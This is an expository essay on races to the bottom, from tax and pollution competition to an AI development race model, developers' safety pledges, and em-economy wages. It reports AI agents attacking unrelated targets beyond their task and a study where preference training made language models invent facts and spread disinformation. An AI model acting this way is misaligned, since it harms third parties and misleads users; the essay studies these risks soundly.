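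Small countries have the most to gain from undercutting other countries' tax rates. Suppose companies earn profits of $1 billion in a small country and $100 billion in a large one, and both countries tax profits at 30%. If the small country cuts its rate to 15% and attracts $2 billion of profits from the large one, its revenue rises from $300 million to $450 million. The large country loses $600 million, so the two together collect $450 million less. Companies can often shift profits without moving a factory, by having one subsidiary charge another for loans or patents.

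Yet revenue did not fall with rates. The rich countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collected between 2% and 3% of national income from corporate taxes in 1980 and about 3% in the late 2010s. Governments had reduced deductions, more businesses had incorporated, and profits had grown. Higher rates might have raised more, but some economists would not count the lower rates as a loss, because taxing profits discourages investment.

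In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million. The agreement reduces countries' incentive to undercut each other's tax rates. If a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes a further $10 million, leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment there. The host country can collect this with a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the company is headquartered can, and if that country doesn't either, others where the company operates can. The company pays 15% in any case, so the host country gains nothing by leaving the extra tax for another country to collect.

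In January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions opened a gap in this design by accepting a "side by side" arrangement, which the OECD announced in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. The second and third ways of collecting the tax no longer apply to groups with headquarters in the United States, which taxes foreign profits under its own rules. No other country had this status as of 5 January, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). American groups remain liable for 2024 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *'Side by Side' Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two's Staying Power*. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* traces the exemption to a June 2025 bargain in which American lawmakers agreed to drop a proposed new tax from their budget bill.

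The OECD still expects domestic top-up taxes to protect the 15% minimum. These taxes also apply to American companies, and a country that repealed its own would lose revenue from non-American companies to other governments. But a low-tax country that mainly hosts American subsidiaries now has more reason not to have one. The agreement has slowed the race to the bottom and set a partial minimum, but countries can still compete through subsidies and on tax rates above 15%.

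### Pollution rules

Many people expected environmental standards to fall as tax rates had, since a factory can save money by moving to a country with weaker rules. Some factories do move. *US Environmental Regulation and Foreign Direct Investment* (Hanna, 2010) compared American multinationals that faced different degrees of regulation under the Clean Air Act. Regulation led the affected firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%, though the most heavily regulated firms did not particularly favour poor countries.

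The harm to people can be serious. When the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, companies began sending many more used car batteries to Mexico for recycling. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen, 2022) found that the health of babies born within two miles of the Mexican recycling plants then worsened relative to that of babies born slightly farther away.

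These moves did not force American standards down. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018), in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, calculated that air pollution from American factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew. They attributed most of the fall to stricter regulation and much less of it to factories moving abroad.

Competition can even raise standards. David Vogel, a political scientist, called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set limits on car exhaust in the 1960s, and Congress later allowed other states to adopt California's rules instead of the national ones. Carmakers could not give up such a large market, and designing a separate car for each set of rules was expensive. Those already building cleaner cars had little reason to oppose strict rules elsewhere, and some welcomed them because their rivals would have to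 catch up. In 1990 Congress raised national standards towards California's.

Limits on car exhaust differ from the rules on battery recycling because they apply to the product rather than the factory. An owner can escape a limit on factory smoke by moving the factory, but a limit on exhaust applies where the car is sold, no matter where it was made. The California effect therefore needs a large market that wants high standards, and it does little for people who live near factories making goods for export.

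### Two agreements that held

In the cases so far, either governments imposed restraint or nobody did. But Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, collected examples of people who restrained themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she draws on fieldwork by Fikret Berkes to describe the inshore fishery at Alanya, on the southern coast of Turkey. About a hundred fishers worked there from small boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets, and the rivalry was raising everyone's costs.

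The local cooperative tried out rules for more than ten years before arriving at a system. Each September, the fishers listed every licensed fisher and every usable fishing spot. They spaced the spots so that one boat's nets would not block fish from reaching the next, and drew lots for starting positions. Each boat then moved one spot east every day from September to January, and one spot west every day from January to May. This gave everyone a turn at the best spots while fish were migrating along the coast.

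The rotation needed no inspectors because anyone who took a good spot out of turn was taking it from a particular person, who would arrive that morning expecting to use it. The other fishers had reason to support that person, since their own good days depended on the same rule. They settled the few violations in the coffeehouse. The mayor and the local police held copies of the list, which gave the fishers some official backing, but the state neither wrote the rules nor enforced them day to day.

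Alexander's fish farmers faced a harder problem than the fishers at Alanya, because Mike took only one dollar from each of a thousand people when he switched off his filter, while a cheat at Alanya took a whole day's catch from one person. Alanya's rotation also assigned fishing spots but did not limit the total catch, so it could stop the fighting but could not by itself protect the fish. Ostrom found that fishers at two other places in Turkey, Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir, had not managed to agree on similar rules. Both had more fishers than Alanya, split into groups with different equipment and interests.

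Ostrom used cases like these to identify eight features of lasting arrangements, including clear limits on who may use the resource, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found that most supported her list.

The Montreal Protocol achieved something similar among states. Governments signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required nearly everyone to stop. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the substances it covers. In 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over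 most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The incentives were unusually favourable. The American environmental agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion, and that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion, mainly from avoided cancer deaths, even if no other country made the same cuts. The economist Scott Barrett cites these figures in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). So the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Members also agreed not to trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries received money and ten extra years to make the change.

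Some producers still cheated. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

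### What separates the cases

| Case | How easily could a party escape restraint? | Could others see cheating? | How many parties? | What did restraint cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | No restraint existed | – | Thousands of bands | Land lost to farmers | Foraging nearly disappeared |
| Corporate tax | Easily, since profits move on paper | Partly | 147 in the 2026 deal | Investment and profits lost to rivals | Rates fell, then a partial floor |
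| Factory pollution | By moving the plant | Partly | Most countries | Moderate | Some relocation, but US standards rose |
| Car exhaust | Only by leaving the market | Partly, since makers have rigged tests | A few large carmakers | Moderate | Standards rose |
| Alanya | Only by giving up good spots | Yes, at once | About 100 fishers | Low | Fighting stopped |
| CFCs | Only by losing trade | Yes, after some years | Nearly all countries, few producers | Low | Use nearly ended |

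Six cases are too few for statistics, and researchers study famous successes and failures more than ordinary ones. Still, the number of parties seems to matter less than game theory might predict. The ozone treaty covers nearly every country, while a few hundred people at Bodrum could not agree. Having many parties probably does the most harm when it makes each victim's loss too small to be worth resisting, as on the fish-farm lake.

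How much an outsider can gain by refusing restraint, and how much restraint costs, seem to matter more. The minimum tax, the ozone treaty and the Californian rules all reduced that gain, and the minimum tax weakened when the United States negotiated an exemption. The same governments that agreed to limit CFCs have negotiated over carbon dioxide since the early 1990s, and they can estimate one another's emissions from fuel use. But cutting carbon dioxide costs far more than cutting CFCs, and annual emissions from fossil fuels are still more than 50% higher than in 1990.

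These cases are evidence against the claim that competitors always make every trade that would put them ahead. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer and looser rules could make their economies more competitive. But he warns that competitors may not always be free to pass up such advantages.

A few decades of success are also weak evidence about very long periods. The Montreal Protocol has been in force for nearly 38 years. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting that long, but only about a one-in-23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. We can't distinguish a treaty with that risk from a much safer one by its record so far. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but some institutions become stronger with age.

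It also matters whether people can restore a restraint after it fails. Governments could respond to the new CFC-11 emissions because they still wanted the ban and had the means to enforce it. But in most of Europe, the foragers who might have wanted their way of life back left few descendants.

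## Are AI developers and AI systems in such a race now?

The ozone treaty succeeded partly because countries gained little by staying out. AI companies face a stronger temptation, since the first to build a very capable system might gain an enormous advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

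### A model of the race

Each team in the model has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 1, a team with no skill that drops all its precautions can tie with the most skilled team possible.

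Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8, so it gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so both teams have a reason to keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain equals the loss.

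The chance of disaster is then 50%. This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, because each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had been completely safe, but its chance of building a successful AI has fallen from 50% to 25%.

With n teams, the safety level settles at μ/(en), or at 1 if that is lower. Five teams would choose 0.2. Each expects to win only one time in five, so it worries less about what happens if it wins, but cutting safety still improves its chances as much as before. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

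| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Every case becomes safer when there is less enmity and, more surprisingly, more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. When all the capabilities are known, the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team and enmity, e, is 0.5. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own level to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3. Losing is also worth 0.3 to the second team, because the leader has a 0.6 chance of success and the second team values that success at half, so it has no reason to try. If the two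 were almost level, the leader would have to give up nearly all its precautions.

Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can also reduce it. If μ is 10, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from about 1.3% with two teams to about 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

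Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also has a single finish line, rules out binding agreements, and assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the first column, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers test their models on the same benchmarks and can try one another's products, which puts them nearer the third column.

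### What developers promised

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted a safety policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as capable, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

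Other developers had already made their promises conditional. In February 2025 Google DeepMind warned that it might not follow its own safety framework unless others adopted similar protocols. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

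The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if one of three teams withdraws (with μ and e at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities). But the model assumes that all the teams would be equally careful in the same position, and the risk could rise if the one that withdraws is unusually careful. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on its being more careful than its rivals, which every developer has an interest in believing about itself.

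Anthropic also concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its pledge before a rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. This resembles the overreaction to competition that Zvi Mowshowitz criticised in his reply to Alexander. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that the company has basically given up on hard commitments, though he thinks saying so was more honest than quietly breaking them.

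Conditional promises can also support restraint. Anthropic has adopted some commitments that apply only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. They resemble the contract Nintil proposed for the fish farmers, which binds nobody until everyone has signed. But a company can't easily see what its rivals do internally, and if each one waits for proof that the others are being careful, they may all wait indefinitely.

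### Companies that held back

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it had deliberately made worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained without this precaution scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

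The sacrifice was fairly small. The new model was still a better hacker than its predecessor, and Moonshot kept its general coding skills, which probably matter more to most customers. China had also just proposed export controls on AI that generates malware, which gave Moonshot a legal reason to be careful. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which would still let it match whatever its rivals released. Even so, a company in a crowded market gave up an ability it already knew how to build, which we would not expect from Alexander's general rule.

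Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked the whole industry to slow down. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was improving faster than developers could learn to control it. One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and called for companies and then governments to agree on limits. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right".

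Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that the companies then almost always become more interested in those practices.

His argument amounts to changing one assumption of the 2013 model. If precautions attract staff and customers, they slow a team down less than they seem to. Suppose the added staff and customers make up for half of the lost speed. With five teams, μ and e at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the safety level would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. With only two teams, the chance of disaster would fall to zero. However, this benefit is limited to precautions that recruits and customers hear about.

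Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading the field also speeds it up. The research group METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. The estimate is uncertain, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Amodei published his call to slow down in the middle of the period METR studied.

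At the end of November, Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model until January (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, 2026). Unlike most promises, this required the company to sacrifice something. It is also what we would expect under the 2013 model from a developer far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. But the delay is only a few weeks, and a company with a close rival would find it hard to extend such a delay.

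Companies have kept other commitments unevenly. Anthropic promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as its public bounty programme. It finished in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), but a goal like this doesn't require a company to slow down. Companies have found it harder to let in outside evaluators. Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped short of giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their trade secrets.

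AI companies' spending on safety would be a better test than their promises, but there are few figures. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic used 6% of its research computing for safety in one week of July 2026. Safety research often needs less computing than training a large model, so 6% is not necessarily low. A series of such figures from several companies could show whether competition was reducing safety work.

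The leading companies agree that none of them can solve the problem alone. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These statements are weak evidence of good intentions, though, because a company gives up little by asking for a rule that would also bind its rivals.

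### Should rivals share what they know?

An agreement to slow down needs some way to measure progress. Counting computer chips would not be enough, because a company could break the agreement without buying more of them. Chan and Huamani report that METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

In November OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, to measure models' intelligence, and published its own internal figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi welcomes the step but points out that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after its initial training.

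According to the 2013 model, Pachocki's openness should make the race more dangerous. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to decide how hard to race. Armstrong and colleagues recognise this problem, warning that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The effect of openness also depends on what a company reveals. Rivals can learn from perplexity scores how far ahead OpenAI is, but not how to catch up. Anthropic removed details from METR's report that explained what was driving the company's acceleration, partly because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in the words of its co-founder Sam McCandlish (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

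### Training language models to win customers and votes

Companies can see the race they are in and argue about it. But competition can also shape the AI systems themselves, if developers keep whatever behaviour wins and discard the rest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether such selection would make language models less honest.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and another language model played 20 people who each picked the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the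 audience thought of both versions.

Finally, they had the trained and untrained models compete on 1,024 new items per task and used a third language model to flag false or harmful content. These are the main results for text feedback, where 50% means the trained model did no better than the untrained one.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Type of content flagged | Share before training | Share after |
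|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, the untrained model described a watch case without mentioning its material, while the trained one claimed it was silicone, which the product description did not say. In another, the trained model raised the number of deaths in a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. In their main comparison, problems increased under both training methods in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of content.

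The increases sound larger in relative terms. The paper's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. It also reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which is about three more pitches out of 1,024. The share of misleading pitches was the same before and after training in two of El and Zou's three runs of the check. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% sales gain that came from the other training method. The social media result for Qwen is much stronger, but Llama became more accurate on the same task.

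Real people also preferred the trained version of Llama, choosing its sales pitches over the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that simulated customers can predict what appeals to real ones. The false claims may not have been what appealed to them, though, since the training could also have made the writing livelier.

The results also depend on who is in the simulated audience. When El and Zou used demographic details such as age and income, instead of short biographies, to describe its members, populism still rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation by 18%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

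The simulated people could not return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone, or look up how many people had died. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented facts, which would reduce the problem. Their comparison also can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of further training in general. Training the same models on randomly chosen versions instead of the winning ones would help to settle this.

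The experiment suggests that dishonesty can spread without anyone wanting it. Nobody rewarded the models for lying, and the audience chose what it liked. How far this happens in real markets depends on how often buyers and voters find out they were misled. Some restraints already exist. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job, though they found no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

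### Could people lose influence gradually?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this concern from individual AI systems to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future through ordinary incentives, even if AI capabilities improved only gradually and no AI system tried to seize power.

The argument is that institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Alexander counted this need to please people among his four restraints on competition. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, companies that keep people in important jobs lose ground to those that don't. Governments and the media face similar pressure. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to listen to them, and they can use their growing wealth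 and influence to change the rules in their own favour.

Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages and the rest from AI companies. A general strike that halved wages would cost it 35% of its revenue, so it would have to negotiate. If wage taxes provided only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%, and it could wait for the strike to end, even though the strikers would have the same legal rights.

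AI developers already delegate much of their own work to AI systems. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026 and took part in more than 90%, according to Infobae. The company analysed over a billion decisions by its AI agents, and its automated monitors blocked about one in 47,000. Reviewing a billion decisions at one a minute would occupy about 9,000 people for a year, and a developer that insisted on human review would fall far behind. People at Anthropic still choose the goals and can shut the agents down, so they can delegate decisions without losing control.

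*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption, shared by this scenario and a similar one, that AI progress would continue without interruption while people gradually lost influence. Frontier AI depends on power stations, chip factories, investors and courts, all of which need a fairly stable society. People who are losing their jobs can still vote, and a slow decline gives them time to organise. Governments could act against the new CFC-11 emissions because they noticed them while they still had the power to respond.

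This is probably the best reply, because it relies on the scenario's own slowness. But it requires people to act early, while institutions still depend on them. Farming also spread slowly, and by the time its harms were clear, there were usually too many people to go back to foraging. A country that acted alone might also fall behind its rivals. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the American and Chinese leaders both rejected Amodei's call to slow down.

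Another possible defence is for people to own AI systems that faithfully protect their interests, though those systems might not be able to compete with more ruthless ones. Voters are most likely to react in time to losses they can see, such as unemployment, but may not notice when officials begin to approve whatever an AI system recommends.

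## Why would copyable minds earn only subsistence wages?

People's bargaining power depends partly on how cheap machine labour could become. Hanson concluded that if anyone may run copies of a trained brain emulation, copying will continue until the wage falls to roughly the cost of running one more copy.

### From one lawyer to millions

Hanson starts with an em who works as a contract lawyer and is indifferent to having copies of herself around. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its income would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages, so a lender can profit by creating it.

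The same reasoning applies to the next copy. Each one adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage a little, until the wage reaches the lowest income that any willing em lawyer will accept. Hanson's argument holds even if most ems refuse to make copies, as long as the few who are willing are still too numerous to conspire to keep wages high. In the end there are more lawyers than ever, many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of the profession may be copies of one person.

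Hanson described where the wage would settle in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* In symbols, his rule is

w = h + T/N + e

where w is the hourly wage, h is the hourly cost of renting and running the hardware, and T is the cost of training one em, spread over the hours it will work. N is the number of copies that share the training, and e is whatever extra payoff it takes to bring a second productive em into competition for the job.

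Suppose lawyers earn $30 an hour, an em's hardware costs $1 an hour, and training costs $500,000 for a career of 100,000 hours. A single lawyer has to recover $5 an hour for training, but if 1,000 copies share the cost, each has to recover only half a cent an hour. The wage therefore falls towards $1 plus the entry payoff. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be at most about four times the hardware cost, or about $4 an hour in this example, once companies had scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

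Brilliant ems would earn little more than mediocre ones, because they would be just as easy to copy. Employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, according to a passage of the book quoted on the economics website Econlib.

Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting at Econlib (2016), asked why anyone would want so many ems. In Malthus's theory, sexual desire drives population growth, but ems don't make copies as a side effect of something they enjoy, and nobody builds computers just to have more free software running. The lender in Hanson's story is a partial answer, because lenders profit whenever the wage is above the cost of running an em, even if they don't care about having more ems. That motive disappears once the wage falls to that cost. Woolsey's objection is therefore a reason to expect a limit on the number of ems, but not much higher pay. The population would grow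 past that limit only if some ems wanted copies for their own sake.

### Who gains when wages fall

Copying workers can greatly increase total output while sharply lowering wages. Suppose output grows with the square root of the number of workers, while land, factories and everything else except em hardware stay fixed. If employers pay each worker what the last one hired adds to output, workers as a group receive half of the output. If one million people start at $30 an hour, copying then drives the wage down to the hourly cost of an em's hardware.

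| Hourly hardware cost | Hourly wage | Workers | Output per hour | Income of other owners per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | $30 | 1 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| $1 | $1 | 900 million | $1.8 billion | $900 million |
| $0.10 | $0.10 | 90 billion | $18 billion | $9 billion |

When hardware costs $1, the average worker earns a thirtieth of the old wage and the economy produces 30 times as much. If hardware then becomes ten times cheaper, the wage falls to a tenth of that level and output rises another tenfold. Ems spend their whole wage on hardware and power, so the gains go to the people who own land, energy, factories and shares. Whoever owns an unusually productive mind also collects the entry payoff until competitors arrive.

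Chip owners gain most if factories can't build chips fast enough. Employers would then bid up the rent on chips towards $30 an hour, even if they cost only $1 an hour to make and run. The shortage would protect human wages for a while, but ems would be no richer, because the extra money would go to the chip owners.

Suppose a person works 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour and also receives $2,000 a year from investments. If the wage falls to $1, their pay drops from $60,000 to $2,000. If their investments do as well as the average, their investment income rises 30-fold to $60,000, so their total income stays at $62,000. Someone with the same job and more investment income gains, while someone with no investments loses 97% of their income. In 1994 Hanson therefore advised readers to diversify into shares and property, and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets.

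Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, agreed with him on this point. Writing at Econlib in 2011, he summed up their shared conclusion as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who thought population growth made people richer.

People could ignore the ems and go on trading with one another at the old wages only if they already owned enough land and energy to support themselves. A reader at Econlib (2016) argued that even people without assets could do this and be no worse off. But they would still need somewhere to live, and a reader of Caplan's earlier post had pointed out that land rents would rise enormously. If rents rose 30-fold along with the income of other owners, a tenant still earning $30 an hour could not pay them.

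Owners would also have to keep their property from being seized. Hanson compares humans in an em economy to retirees, whom younger people don't rob partly because doing so would endanger the laws and markets everyone relies on. Caplan objects that fast ems would live through many generations in one human year. If about 100 generations passed in a year, and each had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, humans would have about a 40% chance of losing everything each year.

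Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last a year or two. This concedes a good deal, but Caplan's figure assumes that each generation faces the same risk, whereas institutions that survived the first fifty might be safer for the next fifty.

### How fast could the economy grow?

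Today, factories can make machines much faster than families can raise workers. Hanson (2012) explained in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that giving one person 1,000 machines instead of 500 doesn't add much. If factories could make the workers too, this limit on growth would disappear.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the idea into a standard growth model. Output is

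Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input.

Investors start building machine workers when the wage exceeds the yearly cost of owning the hardware. That cost is interest plus the value a computer loses as newer ones get cheaper. With interest at 10% and computer prices halving every two years, a $10,000 computer costs about $4,500 a year to own. Once investors start building machine workers, the wage falls as fast as the price of computers.

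In steady conditions, the economy's growth rate is

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of technology, n is the growth rate of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets a at 1%, n at 1.5%, p at about 35% and β at 0.5. Before machines can replace people, α is 0.25 and γ is 0.02, so the economy grows by 4.3% a year. Afterwards, machines do the labour, so α drops to 0 and γ rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

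Growth speeds up partly because falling computer prices now affect more than a quarter of the economy instead of a fiftieth, and partly because output can buy more of the inputs that produce further output. After ten years of this growth, output would be about 90 times as large, the amount of labour would be about 2,900 times as large, and the wage would be a thirty-second of its starting level.

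Human wages can escape this if customers want some services only from people. Hanson suggests that being waited on by a real human might carry status. If such jobs keep human labour's share, α, at 0.05, output doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with the economy. Wages would first fall by four-fifths, because labour's share would have dropped from 0.25, but they would return to their old level in five or six years. A fairly small taste for human service would therefore reverse the long-run result for people, though not for ems.

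*The Age of Em* forecasts much faster growth, with output doubling about once a month. Caplan quotes Hanson's two reasons. The first is that a 3D printer can make half of its own parts in about three days. If the other half took equally long, it could copy itself in a week, and if they took ten times longer, in five weeks. The second is that the economy grew much faster after the move from foraging to farming, and faster again after industrialisation. Another jump of similar size would mean a doubling time of between a week and a month.

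Caplan called these arguments "astoundingly weak". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce natural resources, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. Hanson replied that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry. He added that a city or nation able to dominate the world would have a strong reason to remove such bottlenecks. Caplan answered that for the economy to double every month, people would have to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, not just a few.

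Caplan's argument is stronger here. Two earlier jumps are too few to establish a pattern, and a printer also depends on mines, power stations and chip factories. An economy can't keep doubling every month if something it needs takes years to build. But the wage argument doesn't depend on monthly doubling. In Hanson's slower model, wages still halve every two years, because the supply of labour grows faster than the demand for it.

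### Why a guaranteed income would run out

Bostrom argues that if a government tried to share the gains by promising every em a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying, the programme would quickly go bankrupt, however well the economy did.

Suppose the guarantee is $1 an hour, or about $8,800 a year for an em that never stops running. If one em and its copies doubled in number every week, by the 34th week they would be entitled to more than the world's present output of roughly $115 trillion a year. Even if the economy doubled every month, it could cover the guarantee for only about ten weeks longer.

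Slower copying or settling space would postpone the problem but not solve it. If ems expanded into space at the speed of light, the volume within reach would grow eightfold between the 1,000th and 2,000th years, while a population growing by 1% a year would grow about 21,000-fold. Unless something limited reproduction, resources per head would eventually fall until most ems could no longer afford to make copies.

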